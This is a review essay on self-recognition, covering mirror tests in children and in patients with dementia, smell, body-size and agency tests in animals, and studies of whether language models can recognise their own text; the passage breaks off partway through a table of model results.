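Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter (2006), in *Mirror Self-Recognition beyond the Face*, varied what children expected to look like. In three studies with 144 toddlers aged 18 and 24 months, they placed stickers where the toddlers could see them only in a mirror. The toddlers touched stickers on their legs about as often as stickers on their faces. They did not touch the leg stickers if the experimenters had first dressed the toddlers in unfamiliar trousers. In the third study, toddlers who looked at their legs in the unfamiliar trousers for 30 seconds before the test did touch the stickers.

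The disguised legs still moved whenever the toddler moved them. This suggests, in line with Suddendorf and Butler's theory, that seeing movement that matches one's own is not enough for self-recognition. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues also take the result to rule out theories that self-recognition concerns only the face.

Another possible explanation is that toddlers recognise themselves but, having never seen the trousers, cannot know that the sticker does not belong on them. They would then need to know how they look in order to notice the mark, but not to recognise the legs as their own. Putting a sticker on the face of a toddler in unfamiliar trousers would help to decide between the two explanations. If the trousers stop her from recognising herself, she should ignore that sticker too.

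### Children who leave the mark alone

The usual age of passing the mirror test comes mainly from studies of Western children. In 2010, Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported very different results from several other countries. Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests* reports that only two of 82 children in Kenya passed, although some were as old as six. Most of the others stood still in front of the mirror, looking deeply uncomfortable, and did not smile at their reflection or greet it.

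No theory of self-recognition predicts that six-year-olds who can talk will do worse than chimpanzees on the mark test. The children did not lack empathy, which many psychologists expect to develop together with self-recognition. Broesch thinks they knew they were looking at themselves but did not know what they were allowed to do about the mark. Mitchell suggests that children who learn from their earliest games to be part of a group are stunned to find that they look different. A child might also reasonably assume that an adult put the mark there for a reason, and wait to be told what to do.

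Freezing is weak evidence by itself, since a shy child might also freeze in front of a stranger. Asking the children who is in the mirror would help, as would marking the back of the hand, which they can see without a mirror. If they didn't touch that mark either, their failure on the mirror test would have little to do with the mirror.

Upbringing may also change the age at which children recognise themselves. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues cite research in which Greek toddlers recognised themselves earlier than Costa Rican toddlers, who did so earlier than Cameroonian toddlers. The researchers linked this to how much parents rely on face-to-face contact and play with objects rather than holding and moving the child. The psychologist Heidi Keller expected children outside the West to pass eventually. A delay of some months is plausible, but it could not explain why six-year-olds fail.

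### Stages or separate abilities?

Rochat (2003), in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, arranges children's abilities in the order in which he thinks they appear between birth and the age of four or five:

1. Differentiation: the infant distinguishes its own body from its surroundings.
2. Situation: the infant explores how its movements relate to what it sees.
3. Identification: the child understands that the mirror shows "me", and passes the mark test.
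4. Permanence: the child recognises itself in photographs and videos from the past.
5. Self-consciousness: the child is aware of how it appears to other people.

Legrain (2011) groups the first two levels as the implicit "I" and the other three as the explicit "me". This division is close to Boyle's distinction between subjective and objective self-awareness.

If the order is strict, no child should recognise themselves in an old video but not in a mirror. Suddendorf's study did not test this, because he gave the mirror only to children who had missed the sticker on the recording. Thirteen of those 14 children found it with the mirror, which is consistent with a strict order but does not rule out children with the opposite pattern.

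Kristen-Antonow and colleagues tested the same children with a mirror at age two and with delayed video at age four. The correlation between the two results was 0.26, so one accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in the other. The two results also had different predictors in infancy. Infants who looked less at an adult who stopped responding to them were more likely to pass the mirror test, while infants who took more interest in an adult who imitated them did better with the video. The researchers conclude that the self has several dimensions that are moderately related.

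The weak correlation supports this conclusion better than the two different predictors do. Only two of the eight correlations between the infants' behaviour and their later results were significant, each in 50 children or fewer. Interest in being imitated correlated at 0.36 with the video result and at 0.09 with the mirror result. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in such small samples.

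A thesis by Edison provides more direct evidence against a single series of stages. She tested 90 children aged 15 to 23 months once, and ten others every two weeks. The children first recognised themselves in a mirror, then used personal pronouns, and then recognised themselves in photographs. The ability to find an object with a mirror did not fit into this order. Neither knowing how mirrors reflect things nor having spent more time with them affected when the children recognised themselves.

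Suddendorf cites two studies by Field and colleagues in which children did better at finding a mark on themselves than at finding objects in a similar mirror task. If some of these children could find the mark but not the objects, they showed the reverse of what macaques do. Other studies found that children learn to locate objects first. The results may conflict because tasks with objects vary a great deal in difficulty, as the experiments with jays and parrots showed.

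Lind and Bowler (2008), in *Delayed Self-recognition in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, found that autistic children did as well on the delayed-video test as other children of the same age and verbal ability, but did worse on tests of understanding other minds and were less likely to use personal pronouns for themselves. In Suddendorf's sample too, children's understanding of false beliefs was unrelated to whether they found the sticker. Children can therefore recognise themselves in an old video without the understanding of other minds that develops at about the same age.

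### Taking one's reflection for a stranger

Adults with mirrored-self misidentification, also called the mirror sign, lose the ability to recognise themselves in a mirror and believe that their reflection is somebody else. Some treat this person as a companion, while others are deeply suspicious of them. *Using hypnosis to disrupt face processing* reports that the delusion affects roughly 2 to 7 percent of people with Alzheimer's disease and also occurs in schizophrenia and after strokes. Some patients can explain what a mirror is and recognise other people's reflections.

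In *Mirrored-self misidentification* (2001), Breen, Caine and Coltheart described two patients who had this delusion as a lasting early symptom of dementia. One had difficulty processing faces. The other had mirror agnosia, the inability to use one's knowledge of mirrors when dealing with an actual mirror. Someone with this condition might reach into the glass for an object behind them.

Impaired face processing and mirror agnosia affect different components of self-recognition. A patient who cannot process faces properly may no longer be able to match his reflection to how he knows he looks. A patient with mirror agnosia has lost mirror correspondence, so a face he sees in the mirror seems to belong to someone behind the glass. The two patients form a double dissociation, although both came to believe that their reflection was another person.

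Neither deficit is enough to explain the delusion that the person in the mirror is a stranger. People with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise faces, generally know that the face in the mirror is theirs because it is where their own face should be and moves when they move. *Using hypnosis to disrupt face processing* describes a theory that a delusion requires two problems. A problem with perception, such as impaired face processing, gives the patient the idea that the reflection is a stranger, and a problem with evaluating beliefs stops the patient from rejecting that idea. A healthy person who briefly failed to recognise herself in a shop window would soon work out who it was.

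The second factor makes it hard to say whether these patients have lost self-identification itself. A patient with a mild problem with faces might recognise his wife's reflection but not his own, even if he has no special difficulty identifying himself. His wife is probably standing next to him, so he can hear her voice and see that her clothes match those in the mirror, but he cannot look directly at his own face to check it against the reflection.

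Newer studies add more cases, but most do not isolate a single component. *WHO IS THAT MAN I SEE STARING STRAIGHT BACK AT ME?* (Mouta, Fonseca Vaz and colleagues, 2022) reports a man of 72 who took his reflection for his son. He was also disoriented, believed that people were persecuting him, and had lost brain tissue over a wide area. Issac, Mukku and colleagues (2022) describe two elderly women with different kinds of dementia who had trouble processing reflected images. *Mirrored-Self Misidentification in a Patient With Probable Alzheimer Dementia* (Fernandes, Taveira and Nzwalo, 2021) describes another man with the delusion. *Mirrored-self misidentification in a patient without dementia* (Villarejo, Martin and colleagues, 2011) is more informative, because it shows that the delusion does not require a general mental decline. That patient had damage to the right hemisphere and both frontal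 lobes.

The opposite pattern also occurs. *Senescence as a manifestation of Mirror Autoprosopometamorphopsia* (Kalita, Birwatkar and Hirsch, 2023) describes a woman of 37 with schizoaffective disorder who saw an old person's face whenever she looked in a mirror. The sight frightened her, but she believed that it was herself in the future, presumably because she knew that she was looking in a mirror. So a person can sometimes think "that's me" without seeing the face they expect.

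*Exploring Self-Consciousness From Self- and Other-Image Recognition in the Mirror* describes heautoscopy, a condition in which people suddenly see their own image in front of them without a mirror. They may find it hard to say whether they are in their own body or in the image. This is a mistaken form of Boyle's self-identification, since they identify themselves with something they see although there is nothing there to recognise.

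### A man who recognises himself but not always his face

Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, studied R, the man who wiped the make-up off his nose. An infection in 1980 destroyed about 90 percent of his insula and 99 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex, along with much of his medial prefrontal cortex. Some tissue remained on the left side, but brain scans gave little sign that it was working normally. Various theories treat one or another of these regions as critical to self-awareness. Since R passes the mark test, none of the three seems necessary for passing it, at least in a brain with three decades to adjust.

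R also looked at 32 photographs, half of which included him. Some of the others showed men who looked very like him. On two consecutive days, he pointed himself out in every photograph that included him and never mistook another man for himself. Philippi and colleagues then cropped the same photographs of him to show only his face, without hair, clothes or background. He recognised himself in only eight of these 16 and rated some as completely unfamiliar. He recognised six of eight relatives' faces and never took anyone else's face for his own.

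So R can recognise himself in photographs that show more than his face, but is unreliable when only his face is visible. However, the photographs went back to when he was five, and healthy people might also struggle to recognise their own childhood faces without hair or clothes. A comparison group would show how unusual his score is.

R forms almost no new memories, yet he recognised himself in uncropped photographs taken decades after he fell ill. Povinelli's theory connects recognising oneself in recordings with autobiographical memory, because both develop at around four. *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image* points out that nobody has confirmed this connection. R's results show that an adult can recognise his past self in a picture without remembering the occasion, though he may still have needed autobiographical memory as a child to learn to do this.

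R also felt less ticklish when he tickled himself than when the experimenter tickled him, as healthy people do. He can apparently still tell his own touch from another person's, so he retains simple self-recognition as well as most of the full kind.

### Which abilities come apart

| Abilities | One direction | Other direction | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face processing and mirror correspondence | Breen's patient with poor face processing | Breen's patient with mirror agnosia | Double dissociation, with one patient on each side |
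| Mirror correspondence and self-identification | Patients who recognise others' reflections but not their own | Children who find a mark but not an object | Possible double dissociation; the studies of children conflict |
| Expected appearance and self-identification | The woman who saw an old face and knew it was hers | None clearly established | Single dissociation, from one patient |
| Recognising oneself with and without contingency | Three-year-olds who pass with a mirror but not a recording | Nobody has tested it properly | Single dissociation, partly due to other demands of the video task |
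| Recognising oneself in context and from the face alone | R | None | Single dissociation, without a comparison group |

A person with mirror agnosia but good face processing could fill the gap in the fourth row. They should recognise themselves in a photograph but not in a mirror, which is the opposite of what three-year-olds do.

These results show that human self-recognition has parts, but other species need not have the same ones. R and the patients with dementia learned as children to recognise themselves, and had used mirrors for decades before they fell ill. Damage can separate abilities that can only develop together. The patients who recognise other people's reflections somewhat resemble macaques that use mirrors to find food but fail the mark test. However, healthy macaques presumably do not have a delusion, so the resemblance does not explain why they fail.

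The order in which children acquire abilities may not hold for other species. *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos* describes an experiment with five young chimpanzees with a lot of mirror experience. The three that recognised themselves in a mirror were better than the other two at removing stickers from their heads while watching video of themselves, whether live or delayed by one to four seconds. Human three-year-olds reportedly fail when the delay is two seconds. Wrasse also progress from recognising themselves in mirrors to recognising themselves in photographs much faster than children do. These differences might come from practice with the equipment, so they do not show that fish or chimpanzees have a more advanced sense of self than a three-year-old child.

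The results from Kenya apply more directly to animals because they show that a subject can recognise itself and still leave the mark alone. Joshua Plotnik, who tested elephants, told Scientific American that elephants are used to putting mud and dirt on their bodies rather than taking things off. Gorillas often fight over eye contact, and Mitchell says they are easily embarrassed. Some gorillas left the mirror, hid in a corner and wiped the mark off.

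## Tests that use smell, body size or weight instead of a mirror

Researchers have designed tests around smell, weight and size for animals that the mark test may not suit. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, present their test as fairer to species that rely less on sight. But a test that uses another sense can also require different abilities, so it isn't always just a fairer version of the mirror test.

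Unlike a reflection, a scent mark doesn't move with the animal and remains after it leaves, so the animal cannot recognise it by contingency detection or by knowing how mirrors work. As Freiburger, Miller and Skinner (2024) point out in *Olfactory self recognition in two species of snake*, an animal at a mirror has to identify the image as itself, whereas an animal sniffing a scent has to identify it only as having come from itself. Tests of weight and size differ even more from the mirror test, because the animal has to take its body into account but is given no image or trace of itself to recognise.

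### Dogs and their own altered smell

Horowitz (2017), in *Smelling themselves*, gave dogs a smell version of the mirror mark test. Owners brought samples of their dogs' urine, and an assistant put some into small tins with holes in the lids, adding a second smell to one tin as the mark. Each dog then had about 30 seconds to investigate two tins, with a tin of water between them, while cameras recorded how long it sniffed at each.

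In the first experiment, with 36 dogs, the mark was a piece of diseased spleen from another dog. The dogs sniffed the tissue on its own for about as long as they sniffed their own marked urine, so they may just have found the tissue interesting. Horowitz therefore ran a second experiment with 12 other dogs and a milder mark, anise oil.

| Choice between | Diseased tissue as the mark | Anise as the mark |
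|---|---|---|
| Own altered urine and own urine | Longer at the altered urine (32 dogs) | Longer at the altered urine (11 dogs) |
| Own altered urine and the mark alone | No clear difference (31 dogs) | Longer at the altered urine (10 dogs) |
| Own urine and the mark alone | Not run | No clear difference (8 dogs) |
| Own urine and a strange dog's | Longer at the strange dog's (33 dogs) | Not run |
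| Own urine and a housemate's | No clear difference (13 dogs) | Not run |

The second experiment shows that anise was not especially attractive by itself. However, the tin of altered urine was the only one with two smells in it, and dogs may sniff longer at any mixture. As Horowitz suggests, it would help to compare how dogs respond to their own altered urine and to altered urine from a dog they live with.

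Horowitz also reports that, in the first experiment, dogs returned to the tins more often when choosing between their own plain and altered urine than when choosing between the altered urine and the tissue. This is weak support because the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance, whereas she used two-tailed tests for the sniffing times.

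### Snakes, geckos and iguanas

Freiburger and colleagues tested 36 eastern garter snakes and 18 ball pythons, making the comparison that was missing for dogs. They wiped the snakes' bellies with damp cotton pads to collect skin oils, and used olive oil as the mark. Each snake spent 20 minutes in a box about a metre long with a scented pad at each end. Snakes pick up scents with their tongues, so the team counted tongue-flicks, separating long flicks, in which the tongue oscillates at least four times, from short ones.

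Garter snakes directed more long tongue-flicks at their own scent mixed with olive oil than at their own scent alone, olive oil alone, or a familiar snake's scent mixed with olive oil. In the last comparison, the data were about 156 times more probable if the snakes had a preference than if they had none. Adding olive oil to the familiar snake's scent made no clear difference, so a general liking for mixtures cannot explain the result.

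The effect did not appear in short flicks or in the time the snakes spent near each pad. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Snakes Recognize Themselves?*, Noam Miller, one of the researchers, says snakes make long flicks only when something interests them. He suggests the garter snakes may have been thinking, "Oh, this is weird, I shouldn't smell like this."

The ball pythons showed no clear preference for any of the scents. Freiburger and colleagues suggest that garter snakes do better because they are more sociable, and so have more need to tell their own scent from others'. But the pythons may simply have had no interest in olive oil. The garter snakes had also lived in groups in the laboratory, while the pythons had lived alone. The philosopher Johannes Brandl told Smithsonian Magazine that self-recognition becomes a plausible interpretation only if researchers can establish a correlation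 with social behaviour, which would take many more than two species.

In an earlier experiment described in *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* (Lei, 2023), male garter snakes distinguished their own soiled bedding from that of littermates on the same diet, but females showed no sign of doing so. The females may have been able to tell the difference but had less reason to respond, since males compete more with one another.

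### Does the animal recognise itself or notice a mismatch?

A dog or snake could respond to its own altered smell because it notices a change in a familiar smell, without identifying the smell as its own. Similarly, a person who drinks the same coffee every morning will notice a pinch of salt in it, and may well take a second sip to check, because she knows precisely how it should taste.

The garter snakes' lack of interest in another snake's altered scent makes it less likely that they were only reacting to a change in a familiar smell, but does not rule it out. A snake has probably smelled itself more often than any other snake, and it may notice a change most easily in the smell it knows best. One could test this by keeping snakes for several months in cages with an artificial scent and then adding olive oil to that scent. If the snakes investigated it as closely as their own altered scent,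 familiarity would be enough to explain the original result.

Freiburger and colleagues point out that an animal can use its own scent to tell that it has crossed its own path or, if the scent has changed, that it is ill. It could benefit from either through simple responses, such as turning round when it meets its own trail. These benefits explain why simple self-recognition might evolve, but they do not show that an animal has full self-recognition.

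Gallup and Anderson argued in 2018 that if Horowitz's dogs had recognised the altered smell as their own, they should have gone on to sniff themselves. Cazzolla Gatti replies in *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back* that he had already reported such behaviour in his own study of dogs. Self-sniffing would be better evidence than longer sniffing of the tin, because the dog would be using the smell in the tin to find out about its own body. Boyle's doubt about mirrors would still apply, since a dog that smelled something odd on another dog might also check itself for the same smell.

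Szabo and Ringler (2023), in *Geckos differentiate self from other using both skin and faecal chemicals*, cite an experiment in which male desert iguanas flicked their tongues at themselves after detecting their own glandular secretions, but not after detecting those of unfamiliar males. They consider this more conclusive than the results with dogs. It also at least partly answers Boyle's doubt, because iguanas that were only checking whether they smelled like another animal should have flicked their tongues at themselves after smelling the strangers too. A familiar iguana's secretions would have been a useful further control.

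Szabo and Ringler looked for such a link in an experiment with 22 tokay geckos. They held out cotton swabs with the gecko's own scent or a stranger's, and counted tongue-flicks at the swab and at the floor of the gecko's home, which already smelled of the gecko. They interpret flicks at the floor as the gecko comparing the swab's scent with its own. This interpretation goes further than the evidence, since a gecko that smells a stranger at home might just be searching the floor for more traces of the intruder.

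### The body as an obstacle

Dale and Plotnik adapted a test in which toddlers stand on a mat attached to the back of a shopping cart and must step off before they can push the cart. In their version, a rope connected a stick to a large rubber mat. An elephant had to walk onto the mat, pick up the stick and pass it forward to an experimenter, which it could do only after taking its weight off the mat.

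Twelve Asian elephants also took part in two control conditions. In one, the stick was not attached to the mat, so they could pass it with their back feet still on the mat. In the other, an experimenter tugged at the mat while the elephants passed flip-flops from one side to the other. This tested whether they stepped off because the moving mat felt unpleasant.

| Condition | Left the mat, all 48 trials | Left the mat, first 12 trials |
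|---|---|---|
| Stick tied to the mat | 88% | 79% |
| Stick not attached | 7% | 19% |
| Experimenter tugging at the mat | 25% | 37% |

The elephants stepped off the mat mainly when they had to. Those that took the main test first still rarely left the mat when the stick was loose, so they had not picked up a general habit of leaving it. Six of the twelve succeeded on their first trial with the attached stick, but an elephant could try for up to a minute, so it might have pulled, found the stick stuck, and shifted about until the stick came free.

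The tugging control is less convincing. The elephants had no need to walk forward in that condition, and a person cannot pull as hard as an elephant. Dale and Plotnik acknowledge that the elephants may instead have stepped off to get into a better position for pulling. They wanted to put a heavy object on the mat in place of the elephant, as researchers have done with children, but could not find one heavy enough. That control would have shown whether elephants understand that any heavy thing on the mat, including themselves, stops it from moving. An elephant that cleared a log off the mat and also stepped off when necessary would seem to treat its own body as one object among others. Boyle thinks "that's me" requires treating one's body this way.

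A version with 54 dogs had a better control for the possibility that the dogs were reacting only to the object being stuck. Khvatov, Smirnova and colleagues (2021), in *Hooded Crows (Corvus cornix) May Be Aware of Their Own Body Size*, report that the experimenters sometimes tied the object to a hook in the ground beside the mat instead of attaching it to the mat. The dogs left the mat faster when the object was attached to it, and more often kept hold of the object as they stepped off. If they had merely been giving up on something that would not move, they should have let go in both cases.

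### Choosing an opening that fits

In *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025) list snakes, rats, ferrets, crows and dogs among the animals that choose openings that fit their bodies. Hermit crabs find shells of the right size, and budgerigars adjust their flight to the width of a gap.

An animal that always chooses the largest opening will often get through without knowing anything about its own size. To rule this out, experimenters can offer a smaller opening that the animal fits through next to a larger one that it doesn't, such as a wide but very low slit. They can also offer several openings that are all big enough and see whether the animal still chooses the largest. Comparing individuals is even more informative, because if dogs take their own size into account, large dogs should avoid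 an opening that small dogs enter.

It also matters whether the animal chooses an opening before trying to enter any. If it tries one, gets stuck and moves on, it has learned about that opening by bumping into it. Khvatov therefore separates the first approach from the first attempt to enter, and cites work with dogs and with reedfish, a long, thin freshwater fish. An animal may look at several openings, including ones that are too small, but first try to enter one that fits. Researchers also need to control for position and scent trails, since an animal might just return to a hole it has used before.

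The most direct test would be to change the animal's size. Khvatov cites research showing that pregnant women adjust their judgements of which doorways they can squeeze through as their bodies change. Researchers could test a dog in a similar way by fitting it with a bulky harness. If the dog then refused openings it had used the day before, without first getting stuck, neither a preference for large openings nor a memory of particular ones could explain the change.

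Even a perfect result would be weak evidence of self-identification, because an animal could achieve it with only what Heyes calls a "body concept". Even bumblebees take their own size into account when they fly through gaps, and they can do this without thinking about whose size it is.

### Wrasse that compare themselves with rivals

Cleaner wrasse may need to have seen themselves to know their own size. Size largely decides who wins a fight between wrasse. Kobayashi and colleagues showed fish photographs of strangers about 10 percent larger or smaller than they were. Fish that had never seen a mirror attacked both. After passing the mark test, they held back from the larger strangers but continued to attack the smaller ones, without checking the mirror first.

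A wrasse presumably knows which crevices it fits into before it sees a mirror. If so, this knowledge did not let it compare its size with that of a fish in a photograph, and the mirror gave it the visual knowledge it lacked. Knowing one's size for moving around would then be separate from knowing it for comparing oneself with others.

However, the fish might have learned from the reflection without recognising it as themselves. Most wrasse attack their reflection at first, and it appears to fight back equally hard. A wrasse could remember it as a rival it had failed to beat, and then avoid any larger fish. Kobayashi and colleagues could test this by replacing the mirror with a real, evenly matched fish behind glass. If those wrasse also avoided larger strangers, the mirror result would not show that wrasse recognise their reflection as themselves.

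### Telling one's own effects from other events

Tests of agency measure contingency detection without a mirror. In an experiment by Kaneko and Tomonaga, which Khvatov cites, chimpanzees moved a cursor with a trackball while a second cursor replayed movements the same chimpanzee had made earlier. The chimpanzees could pick out the cursor they were controlling. Both cursors moved in the animal's own style, so it had to notice which one was responding to its current movements.

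Many simpler tasks do not show that an animal distinguishes its own effects from other events. A rat can learn to stop pressing a lever when food no longer arrives without making that distinction. Khvatov recommends yoked controls, in which one animal's actions produce a series of events and a second animal receives the same events at the same times, whatever it does. Both get the same stimulation and rewards, so a difference in their behaviour must come from having control. Experimenters can also vary the delay between an action and its effect, as Terao and colleagues did with rats in 2026.

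Like the contingency test for robots, these tests do not measure self-identification, because an animal can control a cursor without thinking that it is the cursor.

### Animals that pass one test and fail another

Vanhooland and colleagues name four species that have taken both a body test and a mirror test: dogs, rats, hooded crows and Asian elephants. All four seem to take their size or weight into account, but only elephants have shown signs of recognising themselves in a mirror. Macaques similarly do better on tests of agency than on mirror tests.

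| Animal | Succeeds at | Fails at | Could different senses explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Stepping off the mat, choosing an opening | Recognising itself in a mirror | Partly, since dogs rely more on smell |
| Rat | Choosing an opening | Recognising itself in a mirror | Yes, since rats can feel openings with their whiskers |
| Hooded crow | Choosing an opening | Recognising itself in a mirror | Probably not, since crows see well |
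| Macaque | Picking out the cursor it controls | The mark test, without training | No, since both tests use sight |

Poor eyesight or a preference for smell may explain some failures on the mirror test, but not those of crows and macaques. The explanation is less clear for dogs. Horowitz notes that dogs can use mirrors to find food or objects, so they get some visual information from them, but they groom themselves much less than apes do and may not be motivated to inspect their bodies. Lack of motivation does not explain every failure. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* describes marmosets that could use a mirror to find hidden food. When experimenters marked them with chocolate cream, which marmosets love, they tried to eat its reflection off the glass.

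These results suggest that the components of self-recognition are partly separate, because an animal can know what its body will fit through, or which movements it is causing, and still not recognise its reflection. But the dissociations are all in this direction, so the mirror test may just be harder than the others. A double dissociation would also require an animal that recognises itself in a mirror but fails a fair test of body size, weight or agency.

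According to Dale and Plotnik, toddlers begin to solve the shopping-cart task at about the same age as they begin to pass the mark test, and those who do better on one tend to do better on the other, even after researchers control for age. This could mean that both tasks draw on a shared ability, or just that some toddlers are better at following what an experimenter wants.

The smell tests add less to this comparison. Dogs respond to changes in their own smell but do not recognise themselves in mirrors. This does not necessarily show another dissociation, because the smell test may measure only whether dogs notice a change in something familiar, and the mirror test requires much more. A fairer comparison would record whether dogs sniff their own bodies after smelling their altered urine. If they did so reliably, and not after smelling a housemate's altered urine, their failure with mirrors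 would probably be due more to sight or motivation than to a lack of self-identification.

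## Whether language models can pick out their own text

Authorship recognition is the ability to tell text one generated from text by others. Experimenters test this in a language model by showing it one or more texts and asking which, if any, it wrote. A model's text is roughly comparable to a snake's scent mark, because both are traces that remain after they are produced.

The model usually has no memory of writing the text, because the experimenters collect the texts beforehand in separate conversations and each conversation starts from nothing. It has to decide from the writing alone, like someone who finds an unsigned school essay in a drawer and tries to tell whether it is theirs. It also can't work out what it would write and look for an exact match, because models choose their words partly at random and rarely answer a question the same way twice. Many copies of a model can run at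 once, so a text counts as the model's own whichever copy wrote it.

### Early results that seemed to conflict

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from text by people, whether it saw one text or two. According to St. Amand and colleagues' review of this work, Laine and colleagues found that several models did better than chance with pairs of texts. But a person wrote the other text in every pair Laine used, so a model that knows it is an AI and can spot AI writing will do well even if it can't tell its own writing from another model's.

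*Self-Recognition in Language Models*, by Davidson and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. The researchers modelled their test on the security questions that banks ask. Ten models wrote questions whose answers were meant to help them recognise themselves, and all ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers in which a model named itself or its maker, then showed each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked it to pick its own.

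Davidson and colleagues compare results from tests with different numbers of answers by assuming that a model gives each answer a score and picks the one with the highest. The scores vary at random around 0 for other models' answers and around some value *X* for its own. With two answers, the model picks its own with probability Φ(*X*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under this assumption, a model that is right 60 percent of the time with two answers should be right about 29 percent of the time with five, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

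Some models did well. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time. But GPT-3.5 picked its own answer over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. It could apparently tell the answers apart, but it usually chose the wrong one as its own. Weaker models generally claimed stronger models' answers, and the results barely changed when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

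A few questions let some models recognise their own answers more than 90 percent of the time, usually because the model began with a stock phrase, refused to answer or used unusual formatting. But no question let more than five of the ten models exceed 70 percent accuracy, and models did no better with questions they had written themselves.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500. Every model then chose each text's author from a list of the ten names. They were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Only four models ever named themselves as the author of a longer text, and only five did so for the shorter ones. For the longer texts, 97.7 percent of the guesses named GPT or Claude models,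 which had written 40 percent of those texts.

One performance demand of this task is that the model must be able to identify itself by name. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet. Boyle's Fiona, who does not know that she is Fiona, might similarly recognise her own handwriting and still not pick "Fiona" from a list of suspects. This cannot explain all the failures, because most of the models could correctly name their own family but still attributed the text to GPT or Claude. Their written reasoning often associated good writing with those families, and GLM, a Chinese model, wrote that a Chinese model might have "certain stylistic patterns or limitations".

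Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a given text. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so one that always said no would be right 90 percent of the time. The models averaged 82 percent accuracy on the shorter texts and 72 percent on the longer ones, which Bai and colleagues take as a failure of self-recognition.

But a model can score below 90 percent and still recognise its own text. A model that claimed 80 percent of its own texts and 20 percent of the others would clearly be able to tell them apart, yet its accuracy would be only 80 percent. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are correct. The model in this example would have an F1 score of 44 percent, while one that claimed every text would have 18 percent. All ten models tested scored below 30 percent,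 so at best they recognised their own texts weakly.

Some models may also have been unwilling to claim a text as their own. GPT-5 explained one "no" by writing that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". This is a little like the Kenyan children standing still in front of the mirror. A subject that needs to be very sure before it responds can fail a self-recognition test even if it has a fairly good idea of the answer.

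(The term "self-recognition" sometimes refers to something else entirely. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing a game against themselves, falsely in two of three studies, and found that this changed how much they cooperated. The models did not have to recognise anything.)

### The quality heuristic

The quality heuristic, the habit of claiming whichever text looks better, can produce impressive results in a model that has no idea which text is its own. Imagine a model that always claims the better of two texts. Its own text is better 90 percent of the time when the other writer is weaker, and 10 percent of the time when the other writer is stronger. If eight of its ten rivals are weaker and two are stronger, its accuracy is:

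0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Average accuracy depends on which rivals the experimenters chose, so 74 percent is not by itself good evidence of self-recognition. The same habit would produce an accuracy of 26 percent if only two of the ten rivals were weaker, and 50 percent if five were weaker and five stronger. A model that could not tell the texts apart would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 26 percent suggests that it can.

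St. Amand and colleagues set out to measure how much of authorship recognition this habit explains. They gave 21 models from seven companies 250 prompts of four kinds, which asked for summaries of how-to articles, general conversation, answers to questions that raise safety concerns, and computer code. The models then had to recognise their own answers under varying conditions:

- They saw either two answers, one of which was their own, or a single answer that had a 50 percent chance of being their own.
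- The answers appeared either inside the user's message or in the model's own turn, as if the model had just given them.

In almost the same wording, the researchers also asked 18 of the models which answer was better, or whether a single answer met their standards. They showed each pair in both orders to rule out a preference for the first or second answer.

When models compared pairs of texts, those that identified their own text more often also tended to prefer it more often. One rate accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the subject (R² = 0.61 to 0.89). With single texts, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, but accuracy was mostly close to chance, which left little variation to correlate with preference.

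This correlation could arise because models claim the text they judge to be better, or because they prefer the text they recognise as their own. In the second case, every model, however weak, should claim and prefer its own answers, but some did the reverse. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a mid-ranking one, identified their own answers significantly less than half the time in several subjects. They must have been claiming other models' answers that they judged to be better.

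People's ratings of the models provide similar evidence. The Arena leaderboard gives each model an Elo rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. A model was more likely to recognise its own text when its rating was higher than its rival's, and the difference in ratings accounted for 23 to 34 percent of the variation in its accuracy. When the pairs were in the user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points of difference. With a gap of 100 points, people prefer the stronger model's answer about 64 percent of the time, 14 percentage points above half. Accuracy therefore changed by about as much as it would if the models simply claimed the answers that people prefer.

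### Accuracy against equally strong writers

The quality heuristic predicts an accuracy of 50 percent when both writers are equally good. St. Amand and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy in this case by fitting the equation

accuracy = *α* + *β* × (model's rating − rival's rating)

in which *β* is the effect of the difference in strength and *α* is the accuracy that remains when there is no difference. The table counts models with reasoning turned on and off separately, and the last column gives the number whose 95 percent interval lies wholly above 50 percent.

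| What the model sees | Average accuracy against an equal | Models above 50% | Clearly above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts in the user's message | 60% | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| One text in the user's message | 54% | 19 of 23 | 19 |
| Two texts in its own turns | 60% | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| One text in its own turn | 52% | 8 of 12 | 8 |

Most models therefore seem to have some ability to recognise their own text that the quality heuristic does not explain, but for a typical model this ability is small. Given two texts in the user's message, a typical model would correctly pick its own about 60 percent of the time if the other text came from a model with the same rating, 75 percent if the other model was rated 100 points lower, and 45 percent if it was rated 100 points higher.

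Models vary widely around these averages. The next table gives estimates for a few of them, again against an equally strong rival, with the texts in the user's message.

| Model | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
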